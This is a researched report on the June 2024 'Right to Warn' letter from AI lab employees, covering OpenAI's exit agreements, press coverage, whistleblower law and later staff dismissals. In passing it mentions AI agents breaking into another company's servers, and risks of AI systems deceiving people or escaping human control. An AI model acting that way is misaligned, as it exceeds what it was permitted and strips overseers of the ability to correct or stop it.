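# The "Right to Warn" letter of June 4, 2024: its publication and first press coverage

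## Who published the letter, and what led them to it?

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is an open letter about whether people who work at AI companies may speak publicly about the dangers of what they build. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's central AI laboratory, published it on June 4, 2024, at righttowarn.ai. Six of them withheld their names. Three prominent computer scientists, separate from the thirteen, endorsed the letter. The signatories ask AI companies to commit to four principles. In short, companies would let employees raise concerns about risk without punishment and give them somewhere to take those concerns. The same day, The New York Times ran a story by Kevin Roose in which members of the group accused OpenAI of recklessness.

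The signatories describe themselves as employees at "frontier AI companies", which build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and their competitor Anthropic all fit the description. OpenAI's stated mission is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work a human can, although definitions vary. The gravest danger the signatories name is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts on its own.

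### OpenAI before the letter

Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI, and most of what led to the letter happened there. Sam Altman and several co-founders started OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory in December 2015, according to the Observer. They added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, describes the result as "a capped-profit company ultimately controlled by a nonprofit". This structure was meant to provide accountability. Altman, the chief executive, told an interviewer in 2023 that the board could fire him and that this was important.

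In November 2023 the board fired Altman over concerns about his candor, according to Roose's Times story, which the NZ Herald reprinted. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board left. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated and found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to TIME. Some employees nevertheless concluded that the nonprofit could not restrain the business. Carroll Wainwright, one of the thirteen Right to Warn signatories, said on leaving that his faith in the nonprofit structure had "significantly waned", according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

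Six months after the firing, OpenAI lost both leaders of its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, had voted to remove Altman and then publicly regretted it. He resigned in mid-May 2024 with a friendly message. Jan Leike at first posted only "I resigned", then wrote on May 17 that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". Neither signed the open letter, though Roose writes that their exits spurred other former employees to speak out.

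### Kokotajlo's resignation and the exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo had quit a month before them, in April 2024. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast progress in AI. When he resigned, he told his team by email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He also announced his resignation on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write.

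OpenAI's standard paperwork for departing staff included a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company, even with public facts. The company tied this agreement to vested equity, the stake an employee has already earned as pay. Kokotajlo described his choice in a June 4 thread on X, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in the newsletter post *OpenAI #8*. He wrote that the paperwork and his exchanges with the company made clear that he would lose the equity in 60 days if he refused to sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak up later was worth more. He told OpenAI he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his refusal.

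Kokotajlo told Roose that his OpenAI equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. A TIME profile later that year gave the value as about $2 million. Former employees could sell their equity only with the company's permission, so both figures are estimates.

His April posts left all of this out. AIWI dates the disclosure to May 11, when Kokotajlo confirmed in a LessWrong comment that he had not signed and put the equity at about 85 percent of his family's net worth. The comment spread quickly on X. On May 17 Piper published her report in Vox. She had seen the exit agreement, which barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who declined to sign it or later broke its terms could lose all their vested equity. The secrecy clause largely explains why outsiders heard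 about the practice so late, since only people who had not signed, such as Kokotajlo, were free to mention it.

OpenAI backed down over the following week. On the night of publication, it first said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources close to the company saw this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." On May 18 Altman admitted on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". On May 22 Vox published a second story, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Its reporters found two cases in which the termination papers gave people seven days to decide whether to sign. AIWI cites Vox's reporting as evidence against Altman's account because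 it indicated that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the provisions.

Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting that same Wednesday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, the company told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", in a message Bloomberg reviewed for *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also promised to remove the language from its exit papers and released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised. Kokotajlo therefore risked his equity but did not lose it. Accounts that say he forfeited it describe his position before May 23.

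Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who later signed the letter, posted on May 24 that he had signed his non-disparagement agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI released former employees on different terms. William Saunders, another signatory of the letter, received an email in which OpenAI wrote only that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Jeremy Schlatter, who worked there in 2017, was fully released from the non-disparagement terms, but he hesitated to mention it because he thought he still had to hide that the agreement had existed. He had to write to the company for permission. At the end of May, Adam Scholl and a co-author argued in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the company had silenced hundreds of former employees, few of whom had publicly confirmed their release.

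### The contract that stayed in force

All of these concessions concerned non-disparagement. A confidentiality agreement is a separate contract that forbids someone to reveal a company's non-public information. Kokotajlo had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined, and refusing the exit papers did not lift them. In May, he wrote on LessWrong that he was "still not completely free to speak".

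Suppose a former employee believes that a company rushed a product to market. A non-disparagement agreement bars her from saying so, even if she relies entirely on newspaper reports. Under a confidentiality agreement, she may say it and cite the newspapers, but she may not describe the internal test results that convinced her. So someone in Kokotajlo's position could call OpenAI reckless and still be unable to produce the evidence.

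Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the exit agreement, said in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces that confidentiality was among the biggest obstacles to safety-related criticism of AI companies. She reasoned that confidentiality already covers anything an employee observes internally, so the non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. She did not recall the threat to her equity ever affecting her decisions. She also gave weight to informal pressures, such as a company's power to make life harder for a critic's former colleagues.

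Of the two former employees who spoke most to the press that week, Saunders had signed the non-disparagement agreement and Kokotajlo had not. Despite OpenAI's assurances, Saunders told TIME that by giving the interview "I might never be able to access vested equity worth millions of dollars". Both said that broad confidentiality agreements made it risky to speak in any case. It is doubtful that OpenAI could have enforced the equity threat. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who advised Kokotajlo, told Gazetteer SF that California law treats vested options as wages, which an employer cannot withhold to extract a new promise. He also said that his clients still worried about liability.

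### How the group organised the launch

Lessig became involved after the first Vox report. Kokotajlo said on the Times podcast Hard Fork that Lessig had offered his services for free. When other people contacted Kokotajlo, he gave them Lessig's name. Lessig had earlier advised Frances Haugen, the Facebook employee who leaked internal documents about the platform's harms. His clients and the letter's signatories were overlapping but different groups. *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024) describes him as counsel to "some of those employees". About a week after the launch, he told Gazetteer SF that he represented 15 former OpenAI employees, more than twice as many as had signed the letter.

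Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press, in *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, identifies Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer, as organisers of the letter. The organisers had prepared for press coverage. The letter's website gives separate email addresses for general and press enquiries. Kokotajlo gave reporters a written statement, and an early version of the AP story in the Daily Journal quotes more of it than the final one, including his charge that companies were "disregarding the risks and impact of AI". Ziegler spoke to the AP on the day the letter was published. Kokotajlo, Saunders and Lessig spoke to Roose, whose story already carried replies from OpenAI and Microsoft, so the Times must have known about the letter before it was published. Kokotajlo, Hilton and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explained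 their reasons on X.

Podcasts followed on June 7. Hard Fork's *A Conversation With Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada* (2024) included one of Kokotajlo's first public interviews, and Saunders appeared in Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024). Such interviews are ordinary practice for a public campaign, but they meant that much of the first coverage drew on the same three or four people.

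It is not publicly known who drafted the letter. The Center for Humane Technology calls Saunders one of the letter's "writers", but uses the same word for the whole group. Roose writes that the members had rallied "in recent days", and AIWI acknowledges that "little is publicly known about how the coalition formed". It is also not publicly known who approached the endorsers, or how many employees saw the letter and declined to sign.

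### The thirteen signatories

Some outlets miscounted the group, so the breakdown is worth setting out from the letter itself.

| Signatory | Affiliation in the letter | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Hilton | formerly OpenAI | researcher; left in 2023 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | formerly OpenAI | governance research and forecasting, 2022–2024 |
| William Saunders | formerly OpenAI | research engineer on the superalignment team, 2021–2024 |
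| Carroll Wainwright | formerly OpenAI | alignment researcher, 2021–2024; helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT |
| Daniel Ziegler | formerly OpenAI | engineer on techniques later used in ChatGPT, 2018–2021 |
| Two anonymous | formerly OpenAI | not public |
| Four anonymous | currently OpenAI | not public |
| Ramana Kumar | formerly Google DeepMind | AI safety and formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as specified) |
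| Neel Nanda | currently Google DeepMind, formerly Anthropic | interpretability (working out what happens inside AI models) |

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Bengio and Hinton had shared computer science's highest award, and Hinton had left Google in 2023 to draw attention to AI safety. Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, called the letter "quite brave and effective, particularly as it’s coming from the inside" in The Drum's *AI researchers with ties to OpenAI and Google speak up* (2024). All three had already warned that future AI could threaten humanity's existence. Their support gave the request authority, but none of them could confirm from inside knowledge what happened at OpenAI.

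Thirteen signatures are weak evidence of opinion at OpenAI. The company employed roughly 770 people at the start of 2024 and more than 1,500 by late in the year, according to CIO&Leader's *OpenAI plans to scale upto 8,000 employees by 2026*. Around the time of the letter, The Observer cited a LinkedIn figure of over 2,000. By any of these counts, the four current employees who signed made up about half of one percent of the staff or less, and all four signed anonymously. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, judged that most employees seemed content.

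Four current OpenAI employees signed the June letter, compared with the 747 who had backed Altman in November, but the two letters put employees under opposite pressures. Newton points out that Altman's return protected equity worth millions of dollars to employees. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a superalignment researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, said that staff had felt pressure to sign in November, and Mowshowitz concludes that little can be inferred from the near-unanimous figure about what people believed. Kokotajlo told Roose that the current employees who signed in June stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. At least four people inside the company sympathised with the June letter, and the evidence does not allow a good guess at how many more did.

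The signatories were also unrepresentative, since most of the named ones had worked on AI safety or forecasting. O'Brien reports that several had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose causes include preventing the worst effects of AI. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 OpenAI staff had worked on the safety of AGI and that about 16 were left. If the four anonymous employees belonged to that group, they were a sizeable part of it, but their jobs are unknown.

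Nanda, the only current employee of either company to sign by name, wrote on X that he had nothing he wanted to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI must prove that it deserves public trust, and partly to make clear that the appeal was not only about OpenAI.

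## What did the letter claim, and what did it ask for?

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* consists of five short paragraphs of argument, the four principles, the signatories' names and nine references. It begins by affirming AI's potential "to deliver unprecedented benefits to humanity". It does not accuse any company by name or describe any incident, which readers who saw the letter alongside the interviews could easily miss. That summer, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), told Altman that the group had announced in its letter that it had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Those words are from Kokotajlo's resignation email, not the letter.

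### The risks and the nine references

The signatories list risks that range from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities", through manipulation and misinformation, to loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". They write that AI companies, governments and other experts have acknowledged "these risks", and give three references for each group. Each reference is a short quotation, often abridged.

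| Reference | Harms in the quoted passage | Loss of control or extinction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | misuse, drastic accidents, disruption of society | "existential" risks |
| Anthropic | disruption of jobs, the economy and power structures; bias and dishonesty in existing systems | a highly competent system with goals that conflict with human interests |
| Google DeepMind | cyberattacks, deception, manipulation, weapons | harmful actions that nobody intended |
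| US government | fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, threats to national security | neither |
| UK government | unaccountable power, disinformation, cyberattacks, chemical weapons | neither |
| Bletchley Declaration (29 countries represented) | cybersecurity and biotechnology; "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | neither |
| FAccT statement, from researchers on fairness and accountability in computing | biased algorithms that deny health care, manipulation, misinformation | neither |
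| Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks | bias, disinformation, damage to democracy, lost jobs | unspecified "larger-scale risks" |
| Center for AI Safety statement | pandemics and nuclear war, as comparisons | extinction |

Support for the milder risks is broad. Four of the nine passages mention misinformation or disinformation, and most touch on bias, discrimination or concentrated power. Only the Center for AI Safety statement contains the word "extinction". OpenAI uses "existential", which in this field usually means extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind passages describe how people might lose control of an AI system but do not say that everyone could die. The three government quotations do not address loss of control or extinction, so they do not show that governments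 had acknowledged a risk of extinction. None of the nine passages gives a probability.

The rest of the letter's argument does not depend on the risk of extinction. An employee who finds that a model discriminates against patients is bound by the same contract as one who fears a catastrophe. Hilton made this point in support of the letter, in a thread that Mowshowitz reprints. He hoped the FAccT and open-source communities would support it, as well as people worried about catastrophe, and did not think the issues were "specific to any one flavor of risk or harm".

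### Why employees, and why the public?

The signatories argue that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" (OpenAI's nonprofit board was the best-known example) are not enough to change this. They say the companies know much that outsiders do not, including what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. Without effective government oversight, they argue, current and former employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies accountable. They add that confidentiality agreements prevent employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company, and that ordinary whistleblower law offers little help because it focuses on illegal activity, which many of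 the risks don't involve.

The letter gives no reference for any of these steps. The signatories say that some of them fear retaliation "given the history of such cases across the industry", but they cite no case.

The letter's legal claim is the easiest to confirm. California's whistleblower statute, which *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) calls the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies, covered only reports of lawbreaking. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) finds that state laws mostly protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as an exception. Some workers in other fields have broader protection. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law, and railroad workers may report hazardous conditions.

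It is harder to argue that employees who know about the danger should therefore be free to tell the public. The signatories make this claim conditional, holding "so long as there is no effective government oversight". If a competent regulator could receive company secrets in confidence, an employee would have much less reason to call a newspaper.

### The four principles

The signatories address their demands to companies, not to legislators. They ask each advanced AI company to commit to the following:

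1. It will not make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the same bodies or with the public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
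4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

The signatories attach conditions to the fourth principle. They accept that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". "Retain" is an odd word here, since the signatories have just complained that their contracts deny them that freedom. They also don't say who decides whether a process is "adequate" or has "failed".

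Suppose a company publicly promises to spend four weeks checking whether a new model could help with cyberattacks, then stops after one week to keep a launch date. An engineer there finds out, but the company has broken no law. Hilton worried about something similar at OpenAI. He called its Preparedness Framework, a published plan for testing dangerous capabilities, "well-drafted and thorough", but feared that the teams who carry it out might get too little time and have nowhere to turn outside the company.

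In June 2024 the engineer could complain to her manager and, if she worked at OpenAI, call an anonymous hotline, which had existed since April according to AIWI. Going to a government agency would be risky. Bullock and Arnold discuss a comparable case, in which the company also misrepresents its test results, and doubt that the employee would have any legal recourse if the company fired her. Going to a journalist would breach her confidentiality agreement, so the company could fire her and sue. Hilton adds that until shortly before the letter, anyone OpenAI fired for such a breach could also lose their vested equity under its sign-on agreements.

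Under the first principle, she could resign, call the company careless and keep her equity, but she could not reveal how long the test had lasted. The second would let her report that anonymously to the board, a regulator or an outside expert body. The third would let her say publicly, under her own name and while still employed, that the company rushes its testing. It might also let her disclose the one-week figure, though a company's lawyers would probably disagree. That principle's exception covers trade secrets and intellectual property, and a shortened schedule is confidential but not obviously either.

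Under the fourth principle, if she used the anonymous process and nobody acted, she could publish the one-week figure without punishment. She would still have to leave out the prompts that made the model produce attack code, which the public does not need and an attacker could use. If her company had never set up a process, she could go to the public at once.

### "Carte blanche"?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI told the signatories that they were making "a serious error". He accepted that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form. But he argued that disclosing confidential information from an AI company can itself be dangerous, and that the letter's policy "would in effect give safety staff carte blanche to make disclosures at will".

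Achiam also feared a loss of trust between safety staff and their colleagues. Company leaders had long let employees talk publicly about the dangers of AGI, as long as they kept confidential information private. He thought that if safety researchers reserved the right to publish that information, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and the people most worried about a launch would know the least about it. In his view, a narrower request for freedom to discuss risk without revealing confidential material would have been "perfectly sufficient".

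"Carte blanche" overstates what the fourth principle allows. The principle covers only information related to risk, and employees must show restraint in what they reveal and use an adequate process first if one exists. Achiam's criticism of the missing definitions is stronger. The employee would often be the one to judge that a process had failed, and at a company with no process she could go public without trying anything else first. But his narrower alternative would not help the engineer, whose whole complaint depends on a confidential fact.

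Saunders and Ziegler defended the fourth principle as an incentive. In Mowshowitz's summary, they wanted companies to create an internal procedure that people actually use, which companies are unlikely to do unless failure has consequences. A company could largely prevent public disclosure by building a process that worked. Hilton stressed that the public has no good way to check whether companies keep their voluntary safety commitments. He asked for protection for employees who disclose concerns "responsibly", a more modest request than the one Achiam attacked.

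Amanda Askell of Anthropic responded to the point about trust by describing her own experience. Colleagues had included her in launch discussions, knowing that her ethical concerns might delay or stop the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Anthropic also had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety framework. Her example shows that a company can welcome internal objections, but it is weaker evidence about whether colleagues would be as open with someone who might later publish what she heard.

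Mowshowitz took a position between the two camps. He considered the first three principles uncontroversial, although he doubted that companies would manage the third. He thought the fourth went too far, though not as far as Achiam claimed. He did not believe that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible, and he expected the threat of disclosure to do a lot of damage. He found it "highly reasonable" to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people who sound the alarm, but he did not think it followed that those people had a right to keep their jobs. In an extreme case, he thought, an employee should break the rules and take the consequences. He would have preferred a regulator able to receive the information in confidence, so his objection, like the letter's argument, depends on whether such a regulator exists.

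### Did the law catch up?

The letter's claim about weak disclosure duties was accurate in June 2024, and the federal duties soon became weaker. The main federal duty came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which the letter quotes. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold described the government's powers to gather information about AI as "almost nonexistent".

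California Governor Gavin Newsom then signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It protects employees who report a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), two whistleblower lawyers object that this threshold will leave many people with important information unprotected. They also note that the law requires certain companies to set up anonymous reporting channels, which is part of what the letter's second principle asks for.

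Employees can also be protected without meeting the threshold. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and protects employees who report violations of the act. If the four-week test were part of her company's published framework, the engineer could now report a breach of law. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company, but not calls to journalists, so the law falls well short of the fourth principle.

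The letter's influence on SB 53 is uncertain. According to AIWI, experts whom Newsom had convened referred to the letter's demands in their report, and the law builds on that report's recommendations. Bullock and Arnold give more weight to the earlier dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, which they say helped convince lawmakers that new legislation was necessary.

Congress has moved more slowly. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law, and make contracts that waive this right unenforceable. The bill covers disclosures to government officials and within the company, but not to the press or watchdog groups. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed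 nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues consider the proposal's best chance of a vote. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but Congress had not completed it.

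### What companies promised

Companies have made the most progress on the first principle. After OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms, Anthropic removed similar language from its standard severance agreements and said it would not enforce the old ones. AIWI reports that in a January 2026 assessment, only Anthropic received full marks for explicitly stating that no such agreement can block safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero.

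OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) covers violations of "laws, regulation, or company policies" on the safe development, testing or use of AI, so the engineer could report the shortened test internally if the promise counted as company policy. The January revision, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), gives "AI Safety Concern" a separate heading from misconduct. As of January 2026, OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. In a survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but kept them private.

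A company policy protects employees less than a law does. In a critique of OpenAI's policy, AIWI points out that internal rules seldom give employees rights they can enforce in court, and that American technology companies usually reserve the power to dismiss staff at will. It also cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Employees who use the proper channel first, as the fourth principle requires, can therefore still face retaliation. The figure does not prove that internal reporting is more dangerous than going outside, since most whistleblowers probably start inside the company.

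### The dismissals of 2026

Retaliation is hard to prove even when the facts suggest it. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. On October 9 the company wrote that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the researchers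 of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

The researchers gave their own account to OpenAI's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they followed the company's norms at the time. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July. He wrote on X that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and understood that he had senior support. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported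 it within minutes.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly fired the three researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Twenty House Democrats took up the case on October 29, asking what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal.

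The three say they gave no confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, so their case is not a clear test of the fourth principle, which protects people who knowingly publish such information after other routes fail. It bears more directly on the demand that employees be able to take concerns to independent experts. Deleted messages could be consistent with either a leak or ordinary caution, and neither side's public account establishes which it was.

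In their letter, the lawmakers also describe a case much closer to the engineer's. Citing The New York Times, they write that months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing needed to go quickly to keep the releases on schedule.

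## What did The New York Times report, and what supported the charge of recklessness?

"OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance", the New York Times story by technology columnist Kevin Roose, is much harsher than the letter and focuses on OpenAI rather than the whole industry. Roose reported the members' view that OpenAI was putting profits and growth first as it tried to build AGI, and that it had used "hardball tactics" to stop workers from voicing their concerns. Vox had already documented the accusation about hardball tactics in May. The accusation about OpenAI's priorities was harder to check. In the text that the NZ Herald carries, it rests mainly on what Kokotajlo and Saunders told Roose and includes only one specific incident, which Microsoft denied.

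### Who called OpenAI reckless?

Roose opens by writing that the insiders are blowing the whistle on "what they say is a culture of recklessness and secrecy". The phrase is his summary, and the closest quotation comes from Kokotajlo, who said that people at OpenAI were "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI. Roose quotes nobody else using any form of the word "reckless". Racing is also slightly different from a culture of recklessness, since a company can race its rivals while most of its staff work carefully.

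The word "reckless" does not appear in the letter, where the signatories accuse no company by name. Their argument is about financial incentives and would apply even to a well-run company. Kokotajlo called OpenAI reckless, Saunders made a related complaint, and Roose attributed the general charge to the group. The other signatories from OpenAI may well have agreed, but the Times story does not quote them, so it would be wrong to say that thirteen employees called the company reckless.

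Roose also describes the letter's demands too broadly. He writes that the former OpenAI employees "call for an end to using nondisparagement and nondisclosure agreements". They do want to end nondisparagement agreements, but their principles let companies protect trade secrets, so a company could adopt all four and still require every engineer to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

Roose accurately reports that the group wants lawmakers to regulate AI, and Kokotajlo told him that a "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure" should be in charge of the process. Readers could easily assume that the letter calls for regulation, but members took that position in interviews, not in the letter.

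### What Kokotajlo and Saunders described

Kokotajlo said that in 2023 he told Altman the company should "pivot to safety", which meant spending more time and resources on guarding against AI's risks and less on improving its models. He said Altman claimed to agree but little changed. The story gives only Kokotajlo's side of this private conversation. His thread on X makes the same complaint but does not independently corroborate it. He wrote there that he had joined hoping for much more investment in safety research, "but OpenAI never made this pivot".

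Leike and Aschenbrenner gave the charge of recklessness some support. Leike had already written that OpenAI put products ahead of safety. Aschenbrenner said in a podcast interview that OpenAI had broken its pledge to give the superalignment team 20 percent of its computing power, according to Mowshowitz's summary. The broken pledge is stronger evidence than the talk with Altman because OpenAI had made the pledge publicly and given a specific figure. Still, OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner, and outsiders could not see how the company allocated its computing power.

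Roose also quotes Kokotajlo's resignation email from April. "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready," Kokotajlo told his team, adding that he feared "we are rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions". The email is useful mainly because he wrote it weeks before the scandal over exit agreements. He also sent it to colleagues who could judge whether it was fair, so he clearly did not invent the complaint for a newspaper. The email shows what he believed, but it gives no example of what OpenAI had rushed.

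Saunders objected to releasing products first and fixing them afterwards, an attitude he summed up as "Let's put things out into the world and see what happens". The story gives no example of a product that OpenAI released this way. A defender of the company could accept the description and still reject the criticism, since early release exposes problems that laboratory tests miss. How convincing that defense is depends on the possible harm, because a company can repair a chatbot that insults its users, but a fix may come too late if a model has helped someone build a weapon.

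### The Bing test in India

Kokotajlo's most specific allegation concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest partner. In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft said the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or later deployment. Kokotajlo told Roose that safety procedures like this rarely seemed to slow anything down, and gave an example.

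Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model and still unreleased. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. The board then learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users. He said the board did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the product out more widely.

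Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this. He said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it.

Readers on June 4 could confirm only the part of Kokotajlo's account about the strange behaviour, which was already public. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, described a complaint that a user in India had posted in November 2022 about a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney. Roose's own unsettling conversation with Sydney had made the front page of the Times in February 2023. Microsoft told Semafor that year that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". This was compatible with Shaw's later denial, but it did not establish which model the chatbot was running two years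 after the tests began.

Shaw's remark about a predecessor is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2023 account, in which the company said that the joint board's processes dated from 2021 and that the companies had used them for GPT-4. If so, a review process already existed when the India test took place. The companies might have disagreed about whether a limited test counted as a deployment.

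Microsoft later changed its account. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says the company confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. It places the confirmation after an investigation that The New Yorker published in April 2026, but it quotes no statement from Microsoft, so the date is uncertain. The NZ Herald's copy of Roose's story still carries the original denial.

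Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker also found, according to Madhyamam's summary, that Microsoft had gone ahead without the joint board's approval. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's own board, learned of the test informally after a meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Hilton said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

Kokotajlo was therefore right on the central point that Microsoft denied, even though he had some of the story second-hand. The incident is weaker evidence against OpenAI than against Microsoft, which ran the test. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against it. A year before the letter, Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned its partner about the risks of putting the unreleased model into Bing. The response afterwards does count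 against OpenAI, because a safety board that learns of an unapproved test from user complaints and then lets the launch go ahead is a weak safeguard.

### The forecasts behind the charge

Roose reports that Kokotajlo saw a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2027 and a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would "destroy or catastrophically harm humanity". In an earlier job at an AI safety organisation, Kokotajlo had thought AGI might arrive in 2050, but he shortened the estimate after seeing how quickly AI was improving. The 70 percent forecast includes disasters short of extinction, has no deadline and is not specific to OpenAI. Roose does not explain how Kokotajlo arrived at either number.

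Kokotajlo's forecasts help explain why he accused OpenAI of recklessness, but they are not evidence of how the company behaved. If he was right about the danger, almost any race to build AGI would be reckless. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent could accept all his facts about the company and still consider its pace merely ambitious.

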